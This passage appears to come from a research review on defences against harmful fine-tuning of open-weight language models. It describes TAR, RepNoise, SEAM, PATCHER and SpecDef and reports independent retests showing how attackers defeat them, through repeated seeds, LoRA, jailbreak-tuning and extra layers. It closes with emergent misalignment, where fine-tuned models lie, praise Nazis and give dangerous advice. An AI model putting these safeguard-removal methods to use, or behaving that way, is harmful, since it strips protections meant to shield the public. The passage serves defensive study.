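Huang and colleagues report that Vaccine made safety training more robust to harmful data on Llama 2, OPT and Vicuna while preserving the models' reasoning on harmless prompts. But the training covers only the weight changes in Δ, and someone who has downloaded the weights can make changes outside Δ.

### Removing harmful information

Another template tries to leave an attacker with nothing to build on:

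L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR(θ)

Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. R penalizes useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text, and α and β are coefficients.

In RepNoise, R measures how far those activations are from random noise. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method combines this penalty with a term that worsens prediction of harmful text and another that preserves ability on harmless tasks. RepNoise applies the noise layer by layer so that the information doesn't survive deeper in the network. This is intended to slow fine-tuning by depriving the gradient of the harmful loss of informative features.

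*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, describes two practical difficulties. First, training pairs the same harmful question with both a harmful answer and a refusal, so adding noise to the question as well as the harmful answer gives the model contradictory signals. RepNoise masks the question to avoid this. Second, the number of harmful examples strongly affected the quality of the defence, so RepNoise depends on how well the developer's examples cover what an attacker might teach the model.

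The earlier one-weight model, which learned its task from nothing in a single step, is a warning about the reasoning behind this template.

### Simulating the attacker

The template closest to red-teaming fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and judges the result:

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is θ after the simulated attack

Here R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want to see in the attacked model. The best-known example is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, and then repeats these steps:

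1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, which gives θ′.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become, and compute the gradient of that loss at θ′. Average this over several simulated attacks to get g_TR.
3. Run the current model on harmless text and compute a second gradient, g_retain. Its loss combines ordinary next-word prediction with the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before TAR.
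4. Discard the copies and update the original weights:

θ ← θ − η(λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain)

where η is the step size. To protect against recovery of hazardous knowledge, TAR makes 750 of these updates.

The last step is an approximation because TAR computes g_TR at θ′ but applies it at θ. The exact gradient would be Jᵀg_TR, where the matrix J describes how θ′ changes when θ changes. Computing it would require tracing the effect of θ through all 64 steps of the simulated attack. TAR instead treats J as the identity matrix, as if the attack would move the weights by the same amount wherever it started.

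The choice of loss in step 2 turned out to matter a great deal. An earlier method, MLAC, tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, after which it quickly came down again. For hazardous knowledge, they instead maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions,

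H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is highest when the model considers every token equally likely. With this loss, TAR eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step, not just at the beginning. For refusals, they used a loss that favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning. These attacks ran for 500 steps by default, about eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the WMDP questions, where random guessing gets 25%.

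| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 |

These results were far better than those of any other method tested, and the paper concludes that strong tamper resistance may be possible. But accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, in addition to the loss of fluency described earlier.

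The averages also hide some failures. TAR's protection varied against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some training configurations unlike those it had simulated. Tamirisa and colleagues attributed this to the choice of attacks used in training, and showed that they could patch particular weaknesses. This process resembles red-teaming, with fine-tuning runs in place of prompts, and it raises the same doubt about untried attacks. Other teams have since broken TAR by changing the fine-tuning or running it longer.

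TAR protected refusals much less effectively. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average success rate of jailbreaks was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The weaker result for refusals than for hazardous knowledge fits the earlier evidence that undoing refusals is easier than restoring missing knowledge, though the refusal version had only 100 updates.

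### Making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

The remaining template doesn't try to stop the attacker's training from working. It adds a term that ties progress on harmful data to a loss of general ability:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM's coupling term is the cosine of the angle between them:

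L_couple = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

Minimising it turns the gradients in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small step of size η along −g_a then changes the loss on harmless tasks by about

−η(g_a · g_b)

which is positive when the cosine is negative. Each step towards harmful answers therefore makes the model slightly worse at everything else. SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage, and trains the model to refuse.

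Directly minimising the cosine requires the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. For a model with 7 billion weights, that table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM avoids building it by computing the gradient at θ and at a point a tiny distance away, then using the difference to estimate the part of the Hessian it needs.

Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%. The model could still learn harmless tasks such as sentiment classification about as well as the original. Wang and colleagues then attacked it with fine-tuning of varying strength. They counted an attack as successful if the model scored above 10% for harmfulness while keeping a general score above 30%, and reported that none of their main attacks succeeded. When they removed the coupling term, attacks left the model's general ability largely intact,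 so the coupling seems to be what makes attacks damage that ability.

In a harder test, the SEAM model was trained on seven categories of harm and attacked with examples from seven others. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness to 77.5%. The SEAM model scored 0% for harmfulness, but its general score fell from 50.9% to 26.6%. Under the weakest attack, it kept a general score of 49.7% but reached 11.7% for harmfulness, just enough for the attack to count as successful by the paper's own threshold.

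A more basic problem is that SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other at θ, but nothing keeps them opposed once the weights have moved. An attacker could also train on harmful and harmless examples together to preserve the model's abilities. Wang and colleagues tried some attacks of this kind and report that SEAM resisted them. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, harmfulness reached 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% without it. They leave attacks designed to get around SEAM for future work.

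### Reusing one long attack

TAR needs a new simulated attack for every update, so simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, which avoids this problem by using each attack many times.

PATCHER alternates between attacking and defending. In the attack stage, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and stores the displacement

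δ = θ_attacked − θ

In the defence stage, it trains the original model on safe answers for 1,000 steps with the loss

½ L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ L_safe(θ)

The first half trains the model to answer safely after the stored attack, and the second half keeps it safe without an attack. δ stays fixed as θ changes, so the same attack is applied to each updated model. PATCHER then simulates a new attack on the improved model and repeats the process, for 15 rounds in all.

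PATCHER uses 4,500 steps of simulated attack for 15,000 defence updates. TAR runs a fresh 64-step attack for each of its 750 updates, which would take at least 48,000 steps without shortcuts. In the PATCHER paper's own comparison, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, TAR 2.5 hours and ordinary safety training 1 hour. A version of PATCHER that runs both stages at once took 1.55 hours but needed more than twice as much memory as the sequential version.

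The case for long simulated attacks rests on a bound on how far PATCHER's training gradient can be from the ideal one, as a fraction of the ideal gradient's size. If the real attack lasts T_test steps and the simulated one lasts T_train, the error is at most about

η(M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train))

where η is the step size, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits the size of the attack's gradient relative to the safe one. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second term, which vanishes when the two attacks are equally long. Reusing δ for k updates adds only a much smaller error, proportional to η²k.

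The first term, however, grows with the length of the real attack, so even a perfectly matched simulation gives a weaker guarantee against an attacker who trains for longer. The bound also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and step size as the simulation.

In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on data that was 20% harmful. The harmful examples came from one of three collections. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used a separate part of the first collection. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, on two standard sets of harmful requests after fine-tuning.

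| Source of harmful examples | AdvBench: ordinary safety training | AdvBench: PATCHER | HEx-PHI: ordinary safety training | HEx-PHI: PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 56.0 | 18.2 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Second collection | 70.4 | 37.1 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| Third collection | 76.1 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 57.3 |

PATCHER cut the attack success rate on AdvBench by two-thirds when the harmful examples came from a source used in training. When they came from the third collection, the improvement was under 5 points, which is within the variation between runs. The protection from weight-space training, like that from prompt training, can therefore depend on which attacks the training included.

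Attack strength alone doesn't explain why PATCHER did worse against the third collection. The second was nearly as strong against ordinary safety training, with a success rate of 70.4% on AdvBench, and PATCHER still cut that rate almost in half. Some of the same researchers built the first two collections, so those two may resemble each other more than either resembles the third. PATCHER still gave some protection after fine-tuning on the third collection, lowering the success rate on a third set of harmful requests from 25.2% to 15.7%.

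The protection also depended on the details of the simulation. With 50 steps of simulated attack, PATCHER gave little protection. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and then levelled off, perhaps because longer simulated attacks drift from the path a real attack on different data would take. Refreshing δ every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 lowered the attack success rate on AdvBench from 18.2% to 8.8%, so the main results probably understate what the method can do with more computation. The protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

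*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also criticises earlier methods because each trained against a narrow class of attacks. It suggests that training against a more varied set might generalise better. PATCHER's results make that plausible but don't test it, because all its simulated attacks drew on one collection.

### Between weights and prompts

PATCHER never trains on jailbreaks, so testing it with them shows whether protection can pass from weights to prompts. The paper compared it with LAT and several other defences. These are the attack success rates on AdvBench, in percent:

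| Training | GCG | Examples in the prompt | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 53.5 | 12.0 | 95.5 |
| LAT | 47.0 | 6.5 | 55.0 |
| PATCHER | 15.0 | 1.5 | 53.5 |
| Vaccine | 85.0 | 52.5 | 99.5 |
| TAR | 67.5 | 40.5 | 100.0 |

PATCHER did much better than LAT against GCG and about as well against PAIR. This fits the theoretical argument that protection against weight changes carries over to inputs. But Vaccine and TAR did worse than ordinary safety training against all three attacks, so training a model to withstand fine-tuning doesn't reliably make it withstand jailbreaks. All of these results come from one small 1.5-billion-parameter model, and PATCHER's developers set up the competing methods themselves.

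The paper's main fine-tuning comparison doesn't include LAT, so it doesn't test whether a defence against jailbreaks also protects against fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues have some evidence on that from circuit breakers and R2D2, which both resist jailbreaks before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with ordinary refusal training and one that also had circuit breakers. Afterwards, jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary version and 84.8% of the time against the one with circuit breakers. The rate for R2D2, which used a different base model, was 78.3% after fine-tuning.

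Tamirisa and colleagues' tests support the claim that protection against prompts gives little protection against changes to the weights. They seem to conflict with Chua and colleagues' finding that circuit breakers withstood harmful fine-tuning for longer than ordinary refusal training did. Both results may hold if circuit breakers delay the loss of safety and the attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests outlasted the delay.

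### Why slowing an attacker has limits

If developers can't make harmful fine-tuning impossible, they might settle for making it very slow. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this could achieve.

The speed of training depends on the curvature of the loss. For the loss Lw²/2, where w is a single weight and L is the curvature, the gradient is Lw, so a training step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηL. If η is larger than 2/L, w grows in magnitude at every step and training breaks down. In a model with many weights, the attacker must take small steps in every direction if even one direction is sharply curved.

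A developer can increase the curvature without changing what the model does. In the earlier network with weights a and b, for an input of 1 and squared loss, the curvature in b is a², so it is 10,000 times higher with a = 100 and b = 0.01 than in the equivalent version with a = b = 1. SpecDef, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, uses this principle. It multiplies the largest singular values of some weight matrices (the largest factors by which each matrix stretches its inputs) and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output.

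SpecDef changed accuracy by at most one percentage point on five tests. With a large enough multiplier, every standard fine-tuning run on Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within about ten steps. But SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

SpecDef also increases curvature, whereas some other defences look for a flat, stable region. Rosati and colleagues argue that flattening the loss alone is unlikely to slow an attacker, because it allows larger training steps. Yet in a sharply curved model, a smaller change to the weights can cause harm, as it did with a = 100 and b = 0.01. High curvature makes the harmful weights harder to reach by ordinary training, even though they may be close.

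The paper's main results concern an attacker who knows about the defence. According to one theorem, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. The theorem applies to feed-forward networks with bounded inputs and activation functions that have bounded derivatives and don't greatly amplify differences. The paper extends it to other common architectures under further technical conditions.

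The other theorem gives the cost of undoing such a defence. Suppose the network has n weight matrices and the largest singular value among them is M. By adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, an attacker can bring that value down to M^(1/k) without changing what the model does. If training works normally once the value is no higher than s, the attacker needs

k ≥ log M / log s

The model grows in proportion to k, which grows only with the logarithm of M. With s = 100, increasing M from 10⁴ to 10⁸ raises k from 2 to 4.

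In experiments, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million parameters, which by itself roughly doubled the model's size. Undoing SpecDef took about 4 times as many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. At the highest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which would deter some people but not a well-funded group.

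Rosati and colleagues conclude that the attack works against any defence that relies on making harmful training slow. This is slightly broader than their theorems support, because a developer could also slow training by trapping it in a bad local minimum or by moving the starting weights further from the harmful ones. They dismiss both options by citing earlier theory and experiments rather than giving their own proof. The theorems don't clearly cover SEAM, which lets harmful training proceed but tries to make the result useless. They also don't clearly cover defences that rely on the model lacking knowledge, which an attacker has to find data to replace.

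Slowing fine-tuning could still help against accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a model's safeguards, and against attackers with little skill or money. For stronger guarantees, Rosati and colleagues point to methods from computer security, such as hardware that verifies what is running on it and encryption that permits only certain computations. These would restrict what people can do with the weights, instead of relying on the weights being hard to change.

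## Independent retests: how often defences fail after further fine-tuning

Most of the good results for TAR, RepNoise and similar defences come from their developers. Since 2024, several other groups have retested these defences, and every one they tried failed at least one test. How often the defences failed depends on the definition of failure, which differed between groups.

### Repeating the original attacks

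*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested RepNoise and TAR using only fine-tuning, the kind of attack that the developers of both defences claimed they could withstand. RepNoise's developers had reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and TAR's developers had reported resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

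RepNoise's original test presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order every time, so repeating it gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the code, data and settings but shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of these new runs. But in two of the three settings from the main test, the most successful of the five attacks left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

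TAR had the same problem. Its developers had reported that WMDP-Bio accuracy stayed near 25%, the score expected from guessing, after two attacks and reached about 45% after a third. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, not far below the original Llama model's 70%. Zhang (2025) separately retested TAR in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that it did better than no safeguard, but that the same attack could succeed from some random starting points and fail from others.

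This kind of variation helps the attacker, who can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A defence that stops 70% of attempts would stop only about one in six attackers who try five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

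Averaging results across attacks can hide the same weakness. Qi and colleagues counted 28 attacks in TAR's headline average, 20 of which applied the same method to the same data with different settings. The only two that used LoRA largely broke the defence, as TAR's developers had also found, but made up just 7% of the average.

The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced each team's own fine-tuning code with a widely used library, and RepNoise then did no better than the undefended model. A small change to the training schedule had a similar effect on TAR. With the original schedule, the first few steps of fine-tuning could produce enormous gradients that damaged the model, and the new schedule largely avoided this. TAR therefore seems to have relied partly on instability in those steps, although its developers had rejected an earlier loss because it stopped an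 attacker only in the first few steps.

One version of TAR failed without any fine-tuning. Asking it the WMDP-Bio questions in the model's usual chat format raised its accuracy from about 25% to over 45%. The developers then released a second version, because biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The second version didn't have this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Its accuracy on a test of school maths problems was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to biological weapons (18.8% on one benchmark, up from 4.3%), possibly because the TAR training had weakened the model's existing refusals.

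Qi and colleagues also doubt that either defence removes harmful information. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's harmful behaviour. TAR's suppressed biology knowledge largely returned after fine-tuning on text that its developers meant it to leave unaffected. If the information had been removed, unrelated data shouldn't have restored it. These results agree with the very fast recovery that Che and colleagues saw in other unlearned models. They found TAR harder to undo, but they fine-tuned for at most 50 steps, compared with 1,000 in Qi and colleagues' tests.

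### Searching for the best attack

Five runs of an attack are a small search, and Hossain and colleagues did a much larger one in TamperBench, which covers 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They tried nine attacks on each model. For each combination of model and attack, an automatic search ran 40 trials to find good settings, making 7,560 trials in all. Eight of the attacks used fine-tuning, two of them with harmless data only, and the ninth perturbed the model's embeddings. Among the trials in each set of 40 that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

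For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. In 14 of the 21 models, the strongest attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to give in to a particular kind of jailbreak and so combines a weight change with a prompt. Jailbreak-tuning was only slightly stronger on average, scoring 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for LoRA.

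Companies usually do safety training during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This stage had no consistent effect on resistance to fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under the malicious attacks, while its base version, without post-training, averaged 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models usually ended up slightly more harmful than their base versions. The post-trained models seem to have refused about as often as the base versions but written better answers when they complied, which also raises a StrongREJECT score.

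Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights released by the defences' developers. LAT and circuit breakers matter most here because both can block jailbreaks that their training didn't include. Neither clearly reduced harmfulness under the TamperBench attacks, and neither did ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing when its refusal direction is missing. CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, had a worst score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Some of the TamperBench researchers had helped to develop LAT and CRL, so they had little reason to understate how well these two work.

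Chua and colleagues had found that circuit breakers kept some protection until the model was fine-tuned on about 400 harmful examples. TamperBench doesn't contradict this, since its search was for the most damaging settings, not the first sign of damage. But an attacker with 40 attempts could get past whatever extra protection circuit breakers give.

TAR was the only one of the five to lower the worst score by much, from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader gave the TAR model 0.24. Hossain and colleagues measured lost ability relative to each defended model's starting point, so an attack on TAR could count as successful even though the resulting model was poor at answering questions and an attacker might do better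 to start from a different one.

Released weights show only how one copy of a defence performs. Hossain and colleagues therefore also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the default settings from the original papers. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities:

- Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's, on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
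- TAR lowered this average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine (the method from *Targeted Vaccine*) cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet harmfulness after the attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

The CTRL models' poor abilities may be due to the data or the training settings rather than the method, since plain fine-tuning on the same mixture of data damaged a Llama model just as badly. Default settings can also suit one model and not another, so a developer who tuned each defence carefully might get better results than these.

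The models in the main tests were small by current standards. In a preliminary test, harmful LoRA fine-tuning raised the scores of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. Size alone gave no protection, but neither larger model had a special defence, so the test can't show whether such defences work better at that scale.

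### Letting the attack run for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens to six defences if the attacker keeps training. They applied each defence separately to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They repeated this with three step sizes, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison. At 21 points in each run, they measured the model's harmfulness and its accuracy on 600 general questions.

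In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful after further fine-tuning than before. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. Counting any rise as a failure sets a low bar for the attacker, because a rise of 0.022 would hardly make a model more useful. The runs show that the effect is widespread, but they are much less informative than 72 separate experiments would be, because the same 24 defended models each appear three times and every run used one random seed and one collection of harmful examples.

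A stricter test compares how harmful defended and undefended models end up. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the most aggressive of the three settings, the defences made practically no difference after three passes. The six defended models finished with harmfulness scores of 0.515 to 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. Vaccine did somewhat better on Llama-2-7B-Chat in the same setting, but harmfulness still rose from 0.013 to 0.393. General ability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attack didn't make the model less capable.

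The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr-7B. VAA trains a model to stay safe under small weight changes, focusing on the safety examples it would most easily forget during fine-tuning. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 in all three runs, although all three count as failures under the "any rise" definition. The defended model started with a general ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and finished at 0.378 in the most aggressive setting. Some of VAA's success may therefore be due to the model being less capable. It is also unclear whether the protection would hold under a longer attack.

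VAA gave a different kind of protection on Qwen3-8B, where the most aggressive setting left the attacker with a nearly useless model. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, which is about what guessing would score on four-choice questions. CTRAP is designed to produce this outcome, but on Zephyr general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

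Zloczower and colleagues could have made SAM-unlearning, one of the six defences, look worse than it is, because they had to adapt it from removing biology knowledge to preserving refusals. Its original developers might not consider this a fair test. The study could also have made the defences look better than they are, because the attack wasn't tailored to any of them. Someone who studied how a particular defence works, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR, could probably break it sooner.

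### Measuring how long a defence lasts

Results from the end of an attack don't show when the defence failed. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps resists tampering much better than one that fails at step 50, even if the two end up equally unsafe. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Let S(t) be the model's error rate on WMDP-Bio after t steps and C(t) its average accuracy on three general tests. Their score is in effect the average over the attack of

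S(t) × C(t)

The score multiplies safety by capability, so a model must be safe and capable at the same time to score high.

By this measure, the defences did little good. Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 with LAT and 0.297 with circuit breakers, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. These differences are too small to interpret, because the undefended model was a different version of Llama and each test had only 100 questions, so chance alone could easily move an accuracy by 5 percentage points. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence, scored highest, at 0.358.

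TAR came last, with 0.145 in the paper's results table and 0.161 in its text. Its average S was high, at 0.917, because it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, so the TAR model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Its average accuracy on the general tests was 0.144.

The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that developers often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best confirmed resistance is only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

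The first comparison mixes steps with examples, and a single training step usually processes several examples. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps cover 9,600 examples, which is close to some of the claims. The gap is clearer for TAR, where both figures are in steps. TAR was claimed to resist 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but attacks of 1,000 steps defeated it. The review's figure applies to defences added after pretraining. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were trained on filtered data, resisted fine-tuning for considerably longer.

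### How often the defences failed

The table gives the failure rate in each study along with the definition of failure behind it.

| Study | What it attacked | What counts as failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | RepNoise, five runs in each of three settings | At least one run makes the model almost as harmful as an undefended one | 2 of 3 settings |
| Qi and colleagues | TAR, five runs of each of three attacks | At least one run raises WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60% | 3 of 3 attacks |
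| Hossain and colleagues | Five released models with defences | Some attack raises StrongREJECT above 0.74 and costs at most a tenth of the MMLU-Pro score | 5 of 5 models |
| Hossain and colleagues | Seven rebuilt defences on three models | The defence doesn't withstand all the attacks while preserving ability | 7 of 7 defences |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Six defences, four models, three settings | The model is more harmful after the attack than before | 72 of 72 runs |
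| Zloczower and colleagues | Six defended Llama-3.1 models in the most aggressive setting | The model ends within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness | 6 of 6 models |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | LAT, circuit breakers and TAR on Llama 3 8B | The model scores below an undefended Llama over 500 steps | 2 of 3 models |

These rates can't meaningfully be added together, because they count different things and some defences appear several times (TAR alone is in four of the seven rows). The four studies cover 15 different defences, and all 15 failed at least one test that an attacker would care about. Only VAA on Zephyr kept harmfulness very low throughout a long attack.

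SEAM and PATCHER are newer and have some of the strongest reported results against fine-tuning, but none of the four studies tested them. TAR and RepNoise had similar records before other teams tested them, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the newer defences fail. Nearly all the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the tests of RepNoise and the 72 long runs drew their harmful examples from the same public collection. The tests could therefore have missed a defence that works only on large models or only against other kinds of harm.

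The tests may also understate the problem, because someone who holds the weights has options other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning can fail under changes that involve no training.

### Whether delay is worth having

A defence can be useful even if it can be broken. Qi and colleagues point out that one standard rating for safes certifies only that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find the rating useful because they know what it covers. A defence for open models could come with a similar statement of which attacks it withstands and for how long.

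So far, though, the delays look short. In most of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If each attempt cost $30 and one in five succeeded, an attacker would spend $150 on average to get the first success. A search with 40 attempts would cost $1,200. The attacker may also need to collect harmful data, and according to the review, it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

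Most people who want an unsafe model wouldn't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because once one person has done it, they can share the modified weights, and the developer has no reliable way to withdraw the copies. Safeguards therefore need to stop the most capable attacker who is willing to share, not just the average one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the goal as making safeguards take about as many resources to remove as retraining the model from scratch. None of the 15 defences came close to this goal. The framework cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found this work promising but robust safeguards hard to achieve so far.

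Delaying an attack is more useful when someone else limits how much fine-tuning the attacker can do. A company that sells fine-tuning can limit the number of steps and filter out most harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues simulated similar limits, with at most 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. They tuned two defences against the best such attack they could find, then searched again for attacks on the tuned models. In this test, Booster lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, as mentioned earlier, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the damage to the models' abilities in five of six cases. Neither defence withstood the full-strength attack, so the benefit depends on the provider's limits holding.

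Defences could also help people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 without a defence and 0.26 with CRL. The improvement is modest, but these users aren't searching for the most damaging settings, so a defence that fails against a determined attacker may still work for them.

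## Misalignment induced by examples in the prompt and by fine-tuning

The tests so far measured whether a model would help with a harmful request or reveal hazardous knowledge. A model can also misbehave more broadly, for instance by giving malicious answers to harmless requests. Researchers have caused this both by fine-tuning and with examples in a prompt, so it gives another way to compare the effects of changing a model's weights and changing its prompt.

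### Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user requests Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. They adapted the examples from the *Sleeper Agents* data (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained nothing like this (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

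*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control groups. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The second control suggests that insecure code alone doesn't cause broad misalignment, and that it matters whether the assistant seems to be harming the user.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues and colleagues add that rates also depend on the grading model and the grading threshold. Across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave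 in very different ways.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. Because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, they compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with over 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in each of two training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code also lowered the alignment scores of GPT-4.1 and a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5.

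Fine-tuning on bad advice can also misalign much smaller models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Between 27% and 35% of the copies' answers to questions outside their training topic were misaligned.

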